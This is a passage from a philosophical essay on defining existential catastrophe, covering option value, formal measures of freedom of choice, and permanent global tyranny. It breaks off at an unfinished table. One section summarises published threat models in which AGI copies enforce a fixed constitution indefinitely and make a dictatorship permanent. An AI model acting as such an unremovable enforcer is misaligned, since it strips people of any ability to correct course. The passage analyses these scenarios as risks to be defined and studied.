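Waiting can also be dangerous, because humanity might die out before anyone chooses. If successors choose blindly when they learn nothing, p is 20%, and extinction is worth 0, the gain from waiting disappears once the chance of dying out first exceeds about 17%.

An option-value definition classes the permanent loss of the ability to choose later as a catastrophe, but it doesn't recommend waiting in any of these cases. Two people can agree that the ability has gone and still disagree about how much humanity has lost, if one thinks p was 0.9 and the other thinks it was 0.1.

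### What the definition gains in neutrality

People who are unsure of their values have a reason to want the ability to reflect and change course, whichever values they lean towards. Someone torn between protecting wilderness and settling other planets can support it, and so can someone torn between equality and liberty. They only need to agree that they might be wrong. The option-value definition therefore comes closer than an extinction-only definition to meeting Alexandrova's requirement that people with different values should be able to accept a measure as their own.

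Judgments based on this definition are probably a little less neutral, because people disagree about what counts as reflection. Suppose a future society settles every question by studying a sacred text, and its scholars argue about what the text means. A believer would call this reflection, but a secular observer might say the society stopped reflecting when it ruled out questioning the text itself.

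The argument from uncertainty also has no force for people who think the right answer is already known. A believer who is certain how God wants everyone to live might see a permanent worldwide conversion as the best event in history. They could agree that humanity had lost the ability to change course and still be glad of it. A utilitarian with no doubts would feel the same about a permanent utilitarian government.

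Such people may still have a selfish reason to keep correction possible. Suppose that ten groups are each certain of a different doctrine, and each is equally likely to be the one that permanently sets humanity's course. Every group then faces a 90% chance that a doctrine it considers false will win. If a group thinks open debate has more than a 10% chance of persuading humanity of its view, it should prefer that nobody be able to set the course permanently. This argument works while no group is ahead, but it fails for a group that is about to win, even though that group most needs persuading.

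Another objection is that the definition is neutral about which future people should choose but places a high value on autonomy and reflection in choosing it. Many people think wisdom lies in obedience or in keeping faith with their ancestors, and they may not see why the power to question everything deserves special status. MacAskill's condition that better arguments should win out over time will seem less obvious to them than to philosophers.

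A defender can reply that reflection is only a means, useful to people with different goals. Nobody would have to reflect, and a traditional community could carry on for a million years as long as its members remained able to change their minds. This reply works for most communities. But preserving this ability probably requires telling children that other ways of life exist and that they are free to leave, and some communities object to that. They won't regard the definition as neutral, and their objection has some merit.

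### Whether successors will use their options well

The most developed criticism of the option-value idea comes from writers mainly concerned about future suffering. They criticize the argument that we should make sure humanity survives even if we don't know whether its future will be good or bad. According to this argument, extinction is irreversible, but if we survive, our successors can find out more and shut everything down if necessary.

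*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the people in a terrible future are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to stop. If they had, the future would probably not have become so terrible.

The value of being able to stop depends on which futures contain people who could do it. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. Eight are good and run by careful, cooperative people. The other two contain enormous suffering and are worth −40 each, which stopping in time would raise to 0. If each future had an 80% chance of containing people who could stop, that ability would have an expected value of 0.2 × 40 × 0.8 = 6.4. If only the eight good futures contained such people, the overall share would still be 80%, but the ability would be worth nothing because none of them would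 have a reason to stop.

Gloor (2018) wrote *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* from the perspective of views that prioritise preventing bad things. Some people had told him that even a 1% to 20% credence in the opposite views, which emphasise creating very good futures, should make preventing extinction a top priority because of option value. He responds, in a passage the Forum post quotes, that leaving moral philosophy to our successors helps only if thoughtful altruists end up in control, and by then they will already have avoided most bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return.

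Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants will know more and might discover considerations that change how we should think about suffering. But he objects to treating option value as an overwhelming consideration.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, largely agree with Gloor about option value but defend preventing extinction on other grounds. One is that if humanity disappeared, some other civilisation might settle space and treat sentient beings worse. Another is that preventing extinction also tends to reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes and promote international cooperation.

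One option our successors might have is to decide not to settle space. They would decide better than we could if they had better values, understood the consequences better, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. But to refrain from settlement, they would have to do well enough on all three. Coordination is especially demanding because a single group could settle space even if everyone else decided against it. If 100 independent groups each had a 99% chance of holding back, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did.

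Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option's value. On an arbitrary scale where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, they estimated that the option was worth 0.07. For comparison, it would be worth about 0.22 if the value of the future were normally distributed around zero and successors always prevented a bad future. On these rough assumptions, they expect humanity to capture about a third of the value of a perfectly used option.

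These writers are not independent sources. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, reaches the same conclusion, but its author learned the arguments from people at the EA Foundation and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already made them. The Forum post consists largely of quotations from Gloor, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and Anthony DiGiovanni. Nobody has measured how likely successors are to use their options well, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

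Still, the central point is convincing, because the conditions that let people correct a terrible future also make such a future less likely. But this mostly doesn't count against an option-value definition. One reader of the Forum post complained that its title would mislead people, because the argument is about preventing extinction, not keeping options open in general. If cruel or indifferent rulers control the future and nobody can ever stop them, humanity has survived but can no longer change course. An option-value definition would count this case, which an extinction-only definition would miss.

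The same is true of a danger that DiGiovanni describes. If people settle space before they have reflected together for long enough, the distances between civilisations may make it very hard for them to coordinate to prevent suffering. If this difficulty became permanent, humanity as a whole would arguably have lost its power to act on any conclusion it reached. Much of what these writers fear falls under the definition, even though they distrust the argument that shares its name.

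A more troubling objection came from another reader, who thought that even reflective futures under human control could be very bad. Humans might accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. This reader thought the option-value argument works best for someone who will make the later choices themselves, and didn't trust humanity to choose as they would. It would not be reassuring if machines that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips first reflected at length on whether to make them green or blue.

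This objection does count against the definition. In the waiting example, everyone agreed on what it would mean for successors to learn the truth, but here one person may see moral progress in a conclusion that another sees as a disaster. Gloor gives the example of an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. A free, informed and powerful humanity might choose that future after centuries of debate and keep it under review from then on. Some people would consider it well worth bringing about, but to someone who prioritizes preventing suffering, it could be among the worst things that ever happened. An option-value definition wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe. The drafter could add a clause about extreme suffering, but would then have to decide how much suffering is too much and whether happiness elsewhere can make up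 for it.

### The test cases

The table applies both forms to six of the test cases and adds a new case, a civilisation that keeps every option but never uses the good ones.

| Case | Fewer options | Lost capacity to change course |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Counts | Counts |
| Replacement by descendants of another kind | Depends on whether their options are humanity's | Doesn't count if they qualify as reflectors |
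| Extinction by universal free choice | Counts | Counts |
| Permanent subsistence after collapse | Counts | Counts if people are unable to rebuild |
| Contented technological plateau | May count, since some options expire | Counts only if people couldn't take up new technology |
| Short burst of astronomical suffering | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Options kept but never used well | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

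The definition classes extinction as an existential catastrophe even when everyone freely chooses it, because afterwards nobody is left to change course. This is odd, since the argument for keeping humanity going was that our successors could decide to stop. If they reflect for a thousand years, conclude that it would be best to have no more children, and act on this, they have used their capacity to reflect and change course as intended. The definition could make an exception for losses that everyone freely chooses. But unless the exception applied only to extinction, it would also cover a generation that freely chose to bind all later generations to its own religion.

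Permanent subsistence shows why the definition has to specify how much power people need. Subsistence farmers can argue about how to live, change their marriage customs or move to the next valley, but they can't cure most diseases or deflect an asteroid. Most people who fear such a future would say that the farmers have lost the ability that matters. A definition based only on whether people can change their own society would not cover this case.

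Whether the contented plateau counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether people could still develop new technology if they wanted to, even though daily life may be the same either way. The same test applies to the villagers who gave up industry. This is a better answer than the standard definitions give, because it doesn't depend on whether the observer likes technology. But it makes the definition harder to apply. People show that they can change course by doing it, and a contented society may never try. Observers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether critics can publish and whether there is a workable procedure for changing basic laws.

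The short burst of suffering doesn't count as an existential catastrophe because people in 2250 are as free to choose their future as they would have been without it. The sadist's victims never had any choice, but the definition concerns which futures humanity as a whole can still choose.

A civilisation could have good options and never use them. Suppose its people are free, well informed and powerful, but spend a billion years on status contests and keep vast numbers of animals in miserable conditions on farms. Every century, a proposal to close the farms narrowly fails. The people keep their ability to change course, so the definition doesn't count their history as a catastrophe, although many people would consider it a terrible waste.

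These people may not have the ability to change course. If the chance of reform were 0.3% per century, there would be only about a 5% chance that 1,000 centuries passed without it, so after ten million centuries without reform, the true chance must be tiny. MacAskill's list includes the motivation to reflect as well as the ability, so a drafter could treat a permanent lack of motivation as a loss of capacity. But these people do reflect, and they keep reaching a conclusion that other people dislike. To cover their case, the definition would have to specify which conclusions a properly motivated society would reach, and so decide the questions it was supposed to leave open.

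It is probably better to exclude this civilisation from the definition, though doing so doesn't imply that its choices are acceptable or that nobody should try to improve them. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can substantially affect the long-term future without reducing existential risk, and persuading such a society to close its farms would presumably be one of them.

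## Whether options can be counted without values

The fewer-options form of the definition, Daniel Dewey's suggestion, contains no evaluative word and seems to require only arithmetic, so it would be very attractive if someone could do the counting. The commenter who reported it in the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord objected that an objective count would turn into physics, such as the number of particles people have, the number of ways those particles can be arranged, and the amount of energy or entropy involved. Nobody cares about these quantities for their own sake. The commenter offered this as a feeling, without an argument, but economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice have worked on almost the same problem, and their results mostly support the objection.

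### How a count turns into physics

Anyone who counts options has to decide where one option ends and the next begins. Suppose humanity can still choose between a world republic and a world dictatorship. That could count as two options, or as 99 if the dictator's police could wear any of 98 uniforms. Most people would call the difference between uniforms trivial, but that is a value judgement. The obvious way to avoid making it is to treat two futures as different whenever any particle is in a different place.

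Counting every possible physical arrangement as an option gives strange results. The atoms of a dead planet can take about as many arrangements as those of a living one. Burning a library increases entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe, but nobody would say that the fire had given us more options.

Greaves raises a related difficulty about objective probability. If the laws that govern particles are deterministic, the actual future has a probability of 1 at all times. At the level of particles, humanity then has only one option, both before and after a nuclear war. She thinks we can still speak of chances at a higher level of description, as when we say a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But a drafter who wants to count options also has to choose a level, and it is hard to say why any one of the higher levels,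 such as chemistry, biology or psychology, should be the right one.

### Why a neutral count depends on size alone

Suppose the drafter has somehow settled on a list of distinct options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare the freedom that different sets of options offer. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same. The comparisons have to be transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The two economists proposed three axioms:

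- All single options are equal: {x} ~ {y}. Someone with exactly one option has no choice, whatever that option is.
- Two options are better than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}, whenever x and y are different.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it again, doesn't affect the comparison.

Each axiom is plausible if we care about freedom itself rather than what people get out of it. For example, a prisoner in a comfortable cell has no more choice of where to sleep than one in a damp cell. But together the axioms imply that A ≽ B if and only if A contains at least as many options as B.

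The proof starts from the first axiom, which gives {a} ~ {b}. Adding c to both gives {a, c} ~ {b, c}. Likewise, {c} ~ {d}, and adding b to both gives {b, c} ~ {b, d}. So {a, c} ~ {b, d}, and any two pairs rank equally. Repeating these steps extends this to any two sets of the same size. Under the second axiom, two options rank above one, and adding the same further options to both sides shows that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of judging freedom a "naive principle".

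Counting options without valuing them produces absurd results when applied to humanity's future. Suppose that 1,000 futures are open to us, of which 10 are free and prosperous and 990 are brutal tyrannies with different official languages. By this count, an event that rules out the 10 good futures hardly matters, because 99% of our options remain, while an event that rules out all the tyrannies is an existential catastrophe, because it removes 99% of them. An unbreakable ban on slavery would also be a greater loss the more ways there are of organising slavery.

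Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to see whether they would allow other rankings. He first weakened the second axiom, so that an extra option can't reduce freedom but doesn't have to increase it. This allowed only one more ranking, in which all sets of options offer equal freedom. He then also weakened the third, so that it covers adding options but not removing them. This allowed rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it.

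A drafter might like a limit because humanity would then lose freedom only when its last few options were disappearing, but three tyrannies would still be as good as three free societies. Foster concludes that the first axiom is the main source of the result. To avoid counting, we have to accept that having one good option may be better than having one terrible one, which requires a view about which options are good.

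The economists Jones and Sugden had already proved that it is inconsistent to keep the first axiom but count only options that a reasonable person might choose, which would be a natural compromise. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a decent future to a future of torture camps. Adding the decent future to the camps increases freedom, because reasonable people would choose it, but adding the camps to the decent future changes nothing. The decent future alone therefore offers more freedom than the camps alone, which contradicts the first axiom's claim that single options are equal.

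### Carter's defence of measuring freedom overall

Some philosophers accept a measure of freedom that ignores the value of options. Ian Carter defends one in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, which goes beyond the value of the particular things we are free to do. Similarly, someone may want savings without a purpose in mind, because they don't know what they will need. Carter argues that if we weighted each option by how good it is, calling people freer would just mean that they had better options, and we would no longer be measuring freedom as a separate good.

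Carter also accepts that the measure should be physical. He bases it on the extent in space and time of the actions open to people, including which actions they can combine. The 2015 commenter considered a similar approach hopeless, though Carter measures what people can do with matter rather than how many arrangements it can take.

His argument from ignorance seems stronger for humanity's long-term future than for everyday life, because we know so little about what people will value in 10,000 years. But a physical measure has unwelcome consequences for anyone who wants neutrality. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. If our descendants could otherwise have reached them, permanent confinement to one solar system would remove almost all the space and matter they could have acted on. The contented plateau would then be a loss on nearly the same scale as extinction. Cremer and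 Kemp attributed that verdict to techno-utopian values, but it also follows from the physical measure, which uses no evaluative terms.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejects counting because he thinks we can't judge how much effective freedom people have without considering their preferences. He compares being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home on one leg. Each rule leaves him one option, but he would much rather walk, so he thinks it absurd to say that they leave him equally free. Foster adapts another example from Sen, in which two sets each contain three options, but those in one are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" and those in the other are "bad", "awful" and "dismal".

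Sen and Carter may be answering different questions, one about how much freedom someone has and the other about how much that freedom is worth. A physical measure could be right about the amount of freedom. But a definition of existential catastrophe is supposed to identify events that people have strong reasons to prevent, so it depends on what freedom is worth, and on that question Sen's examples are hard to rebut.

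### Counting possible tastes instead

A measure of options can use preferences other than those of the person drafting the definition. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) studies how people choose between sets of options when they will pick one option later. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may want a menu with both fish and steak because they don't know which they will feel like. For such a person, a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined may be better than either alone.

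Kreps proved that if these preferences meet one further condition, the person ranks sets as if they were calculating expected satisfaction over possible future tastes. The condition is that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. One way to write the calculation is:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, p(s) is its weight, and u(x, s) is how much option x would satisfy that taste. For each taste, we take the best option in A, then average the results using the weights.

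The formula suits humanity's situation better than a count, because it gives a reason for keeping options open and ignores options that nobody would ever want. But its results depend on the tastes we include. The following scores are invented:

| Future | Steward | Settler | Zealot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth restored to wilderness | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Settlement of other planets | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Permanent worldwide theocracy | 0 | 0 | 10 |

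Suppose that our descendants are equally likely to have the steward's or the settler's tastes, and that nobody will be a zealot. V is 10 with all three futures open, stays at 10 if the theocracy is ruled out, and falls to 6 if settlement is ruled out. If all three tastes are equally likely instead, V still starts at 10, but it falls to 6.7 without the theocracy and only to 7.3 without settlement, so losing the chance of a permanent theocracy becomes the greater loss. V therefore still depends on values, because someone has to choose the range of tastes and their weights, and those choices determine what counts as a catastrophe.

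In Kreps's model, more than one list of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) later showed, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, that the list is essentially unique when the model includes a richer collection of options. In principle, we could therefore work out someone's list from how they rank sets of options, but we would learn what that person expects people to want, which is not a neutral starting point for anyone else.

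Dekel and colleagues' model also lets people prefer commitment in some circumstances, as when someone who is trying to stop drinking chooses a restaurant that serves no alcohol. Under this model, the ban on slavery can be an improvement if people want to protect the future from tastes that they hope nobody will have. In Kreps's model it never can, because removing an option can at best do no harm.

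If we try to be neutral by weighting every possible taste equally, every option is as likely as any other to be the favourite, and only the number of options matters. Foster notes that a proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which resembles Kreps's, can turn into Pattanaik and Xu's count in this way. According to its abstract, the approach in *Notes on Effective Freedom* can also either ignore unchosen options or give every option the same value, depending on the preferences considered. Counting therefore isn't free of assumptions about value, because it amounts to supposing that our descendants are as likely to want the torture camps as anything else.

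Even then, a ranking by size doesn't show which losses are drastic. Suppose the worth of each option is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of n options is then worth n/(n + 1) on average. Going from 1,000 options to 10 removes 99% of them but reduces the expected worth of the best one by only 9%. Going from 10 to 1 reduces it by 45%. A definition that refers to a "drastic reduction in options" would need to specify whether "drastic" describes the share of options lost or the fall in the expected worth of the best one.

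### Agreement without weights

Foster also describes a way to compare sets without assigning weights to tastes. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, for every taste in the range, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. His example is a film fan who wants dancing and no fighting on some nights, and the reverse on others. She ranks four films in opposite orders on the two kinds of night, so no film is better than another on both. But on both she prefers a choice between the films at the two extremes to a choice between the middle two, because the extremes always include her favourite.

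This is encouraging for a drafter, since people who disagree about how good each future is might still agree that an event has left humanity with a worse set of choices. But the film fan has one mood at a time and picks the film to match, while humanity contains both stewards and settlers, who may have to share one future. If only the extreme futures remain, one group gets its favourite and the other gets what it most wanted to avoid, even though both might have preferred to keep the compromises.

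The method also leaves many comparisons undecided. If the range includes every possible taste, one set is at least as good as another only if it contains all of the other's options. Any permanent ban is then a loss, including the ban on slavery, and the method can't compare a lost chance of settling space with a lost chance of restoring the wilderness. A narrower range settles more comparisons. If every taste in it ranks the "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" options above the other three, any set with at least one of those three beats any set with none of them. A drafter could use this to cover events that leave only futures everyone considers terrible. But a single zealot who likes one of those futures would block the verdict, so the drafter has to decide whether the zealot's taste belongs in the range. Jones and Sugden would include only preferences that a reasonable person could have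 in the circumstances. Other economists suggest using the actual preferences of people in a society, which a survey could estimate, at least for people alive today.

### Three readings of "potential"

"Potential" is another way of describing what is open to humanity, and Greaves considers three ways to make it precise. One is to define it as the value of the best future that remains possible. This definition has the opposite fault from counting, because it depends only on the best future and ignores how many futures there are. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because an impossible future can't become possible later.

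Greaves rejects this reading partly because few futures ever become strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in theory restore humanity down to the last atom. Counting only "live" possibilities would still depend on probability, she argues, because probability must be what separates live possibilities from bare ones. She also thinks a dictatorship with a small chance of escape should count as an existential catastrophe, though the best future remains possible. Her point about live possibilities also applies to Dewey's suggestion, because counting open options requires deciding how improbable an option must be before it is closed.

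Greaves instead favours reading potential as simply expected value. This accounts for probabilities but returns to the definition that people with different axiologies apply differently. In the 2015 discussion, one participant complained that expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder", unlike a threat of extinction. One of the paper's authors replied that they had at least specified objective probabilities, which might be something like an average of what many hypothetical observers would believe. The critic didn't think such an average was objective at all.

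The remaining reading, which Ord considers in a note to *The Precipice*, is expected value on the assumption that humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects it, arguing that many catastrophes worry us precisely because we don't expect humanity to act well. To see how the three readings differ, suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 and every other future is worth nothing. Humanity has a 50% chance of reaching the best future, and would have a 90% chance if it acted as well as possible. Then a political movement makes people lose interest in the long term, and the actual chance falls to 1%, though it would still be 90% if humanity acted as well as possible.

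- The value of the best possible future is 1,000 before and after.
- Expected value falls from 500 to 10.
- Expected value given the best conduct is 900 before and after.

Only expected value reflects the change. The last reading also depends on who belongs to "humanity". If a dictator does, humanity's best possible course of action includes the dictator resigning, so a dictatorship might destroy very little potential. The loss could be enormous if the dictator is excluded.

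### Defining the loss by capacity

The lost-capacity form of the option-value definition depends on whether people can still examine their course and change it. It avoids some of these problems because it doesn't compare sets of options. Sen separates the "opportunity aspect" of freedom, which concerns the options people have, from the "process aspect", which concerns how they come to choose. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is about opportunity, so it doesn't apply directly to a definition based on process.

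Foster illustrates the process aspect with Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Society might have ruled out civil engineering, the career she preferred, because she is a woman. A local chieftain might have pressured her into adopting his preferences, or an official might have chosen for her. In each case something went wrong with how the choice was made, and we can recognise this without deciding whether teaching is a better career than engineering. Humanity could similarly lose its ability to change course if someone permanently controlled which proposals people could consider, what they wanted, or who made the decisions.

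The definition still needs a view about which choices matter, because almost any society can change something. People who can vote on the national anthem but not on who governs them have some power to change course, but hardly anyone would think it enough. A drafter could list the matters on which people must retain real choice, such as who governs, how they use technology and which basic laws apply. People with different values may find it easier to agree on a short list than on the value of every possible future, though a libertarian would probably add property rights and a socialist control of industry.

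"Can" raises the same difficulty as "possible" in Greaves's discussion. If people would need a one-in-a-billion stroke of luck to change their government, it is misleading to say that they can. The drafter has to set a minimum probability, and should base it on how people are likely to behave, not how they would if they were perfectly wise and brave. The definition should also specify how widely people must share the power to change course. Otherwise, a single ruler who could change everything would satisfy it.

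A capacity definition therefore needs a list, a probability and a rule about who must hold power. Choosing these requires value judgments, but far fewer than assigning a value to every future, and two observers with opposed ideals could apply the finished definition in the same way.

### What observers could measure

There seems to be no established measure of humanity's ability to correct its course. But political scientists already rate countries on matters such as press freedom and election fairness, and a drafter could adapt some of these ratings to the four parts of that ability.

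| Part of the capacity | What observers could check | How the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Living reflectors | Whether people survive who can understand and discuss proposals for change | They may lack time or education for it |
| Freedom to disagree | Whether critics publish, organise and stay out of prison | Rulers may tolerate critics who have no influence |
| Retained knowledge | Whether independent archives describe other ways of living, and people use them | Someone may have altered the records |
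| Power to act | Whether people have recently replaced leaders or reversed major policies against powerful opposition | The changes may have suited whoever really holds power |

The power to act is the hardest part to verify. Greaves imagines a "secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, with people reasonably hoping to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But advanced AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Observers could see open resistance and conclude that people might still change course, when they had already lost the power to do so. Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, not when people found out. A definition can do this by referring to the loss of power itself and treating signs such as open resistance only as evidence.

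Actual reversals are better evidence than hope or debate that a society can still change course, but their absence is harder to interpret. Suppose a society that can change course has a 50% chance of reversing a major policy in any decade, and a society that has lost this capacity has no chance. Observers who start out thinking the two equally likely should be 97% confident that the capacity is gone after 50 years without a reversal. But a society that can change course might have only a 5% chance of reversing a policy in a decade if its people like their policies. In that case, the same 50 years should raise the observers' confidence only from 50% to 56%.

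Observers could learn more from deliberate tests. A government could require citizens to vote regularly on whether to renew arrangements that would otherwise become permanent, and keep a working alternative ready in case they voted against renewal. If computers ran the food supply, people could run it themselves for a week every few years. Such tests would show whether the procedures and skills still worked, though a ruler might allow harmless tests and block any change that mattered.

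## Testing the definitions on permanent bad rule

Many people who study existential risk fear a permanent tyranny about as much as extinction. In the interview with Fitch, Ord called it "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives. Permanent tyranny is a hard case for value-minimal definitions because nobody has to die early and the economy may do well. But no government has lasted even 10,000 years, so the case matters in practice only if something could make one last much longer.

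### How a bad order could last

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined whether totalitarian rule could become global and lasting. He had in mind governments like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which tried to turn ordinary selfish people into willing servants. They threatened dissenters with harsh punishment, carried it out on a huge scale, and locked up or killed people who would not or could not change. More than 100 million civilians died. Caplan thinks these governments needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power, which suggests that a regime interested only in survival could be much less violent.

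None of Caplan's main examples of totalitarianism lasted long. Hitler's Reich fell after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. In extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident. He thinks how long a regime lasts depends on how it handles succession. While freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about them or it will fall dangerously behind, but what they learn demoralises them. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the main technological danger.

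Writing on Econlib in 2008, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become an excuse to create a world government.

Even a regime without rivals might collapse from within. According to a reply to readers of Orwell on Econlib, conflict between factions of the ruling party would destabilise most totalitarian regimes long before an asteroid did. In another Econlib discussion, a contributor suggests that successors tend to be milder because a ruthless dictator removes anyone equally ruthless, although a ruling family like North Korea's may be an exception.

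Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at almost any intellectual task, would make much longer rule feasible. It could preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and institutions built on it could pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. MacAskill summarises how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A power that already dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last would:

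- train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal;
- give it control of the government, or make every military and police machine obey the constitution;
- keep copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all;
- reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still had the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. That step would solve Caplan's succession problem, because the regime would never need a successor. MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

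In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) agrees that AI could help a regime with surveillance, military power and succession, but considers global domination by one totalitarian power unlikely. The regime would have to take over a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, which Clare calls "a tall order".

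The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book. He argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and software decays even though it never dies. He thinks a lasting takeover would require one AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, and he doubts that will happen.

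The comparison with cities is not fully convincing, because no city keeps perfect copies of its founders to inspect the current council. Hanson's doubt about the takeover is harder to answer, since such checks help only a power that is already dominant.

Another critic, in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, asks why rulers would keep docile subjects for millennia when machines could do whatever the rulers wanted done. That is a good question about rulers who still make decisions, but an AGI whose goal was to enforce a constitution might go on doing so long after the constitution had stopped benefiting anyone.

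Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, but he concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since made the argument more detailed, but nobody can test it. A definition of existential risk still has to make clear whether permanent tyranny counts, because people who disagree about how likely it is need to be discussing the same event.

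### A rich and populous tyranny

Suppose a world government takes power in 2060. It rules 10 billion people and runs an economy worth $300 trillion a year. It imprisons or tortures anyone who objects, and it remains in power for as long as humanity exists.

An extinction-only definition doesn't count permanent bad rule as an existential catastrophe, since people survive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example where this leads to an odd result. A regime uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. On an extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. They think the worst of the damage was done when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

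In the Forethought essay, MacAskill disputes one possible defence of the omission, which is that extinction is uniquely permanent. He thinks another species would more likely than not eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. On those guesses, the chance that human extinction would leave our part of the cosmos empty for good is at most about one in four. The guesses are very speculative, but a tyranny that could prevent others from replacing it might change the long-term future more reliably than extinction would.

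A recoverability definition also excludes the tyranny if it measures only output and population. This world's output is 300 times the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for collapse, and its population is 10,000 times the threshold.

The drafter could add freedom to what humanity has to recover. Billions of people already live under governments that they can't vote out, so the threshold would have to be fairly low. For example, the definition might cover cases where the share of people who can vote out their government falls below 10% and never recovers. This would include the tyranny and is descriptive enough for observers to apply. But it makes elections the measure of freedom, and it moves the definition most of the way towards one based on option value.

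The option-value definition, at least in its lost-capacity form, counts the tyranny as an existential catastrophe without any additions, because people can't safely say that the present course is mistaken and can't act on that conclusion if they reach it.

MacAskill describes a version that is harder to classify. He thinks that after AGI arrives, a dictatorship is more likely to have subjects designed to support it than the secretly hostile subjects people usually picture. The regime would not need to watch or control citizens who were certain never to rebel. It could even hold free elections and win all of them.

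These citizens still have knowledge and the power to act, and nobody punishes dissent, but they have no chance of wanting something else. A drafter who wants to count this case should say that people lose the ability to reflect if someone permanently fixes what they can come to want. "Permanently" matters because parents and schools also shape what children want, but children can grow out of it.

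### Regimes that might end

Nobody could be sure that a regime would last for ever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's problem case was a regime with a slight chance of escape, and Greaves gives a more definite version. In her "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", advanced technology makes a global dictatorship very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. She thinks this should still count as an existential catastrophe.

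A takeover that leaves people a 1% chance of changing course doesn't count as an existential catastrophe if the definition requires them to have lost every chance. If the definition instead requires their chance to fall below 5%, the takeover counts on the day it happens. Losing the remaining 1% later doesn't count as a second catastrophe under this definition, because the chance was already below the threshold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own definition, which is based on expected value, would count that loss as a second catastrophe.

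A definition that depends on what actually happens has a different problem, which is that nobody living under the regime could know for certain whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Greaves notes that on such a definition the takeover has about a 99% chance of being one.

A chance of 1% is also ambiguous until the drafter says what period it covers. If a regime has a 1% chance of ever ending, it has at least a 99% chance of lasting through any given period. If it has a 1% chance of ending in each century, it will almost certainly end eventually. Its average length is 1/0.01 = 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having ended, is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) ≈ 69 centuries, or about 6,900 years. The average is longer because a few such regimes would last for tens of thousands of years.

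The next table shows how the choice of threshold changes the verdict, if nothing else ends humanity first.

| What "permanent" requires | 1% chance of ever ending | 1% chance of ending per century |
|---|---|---|
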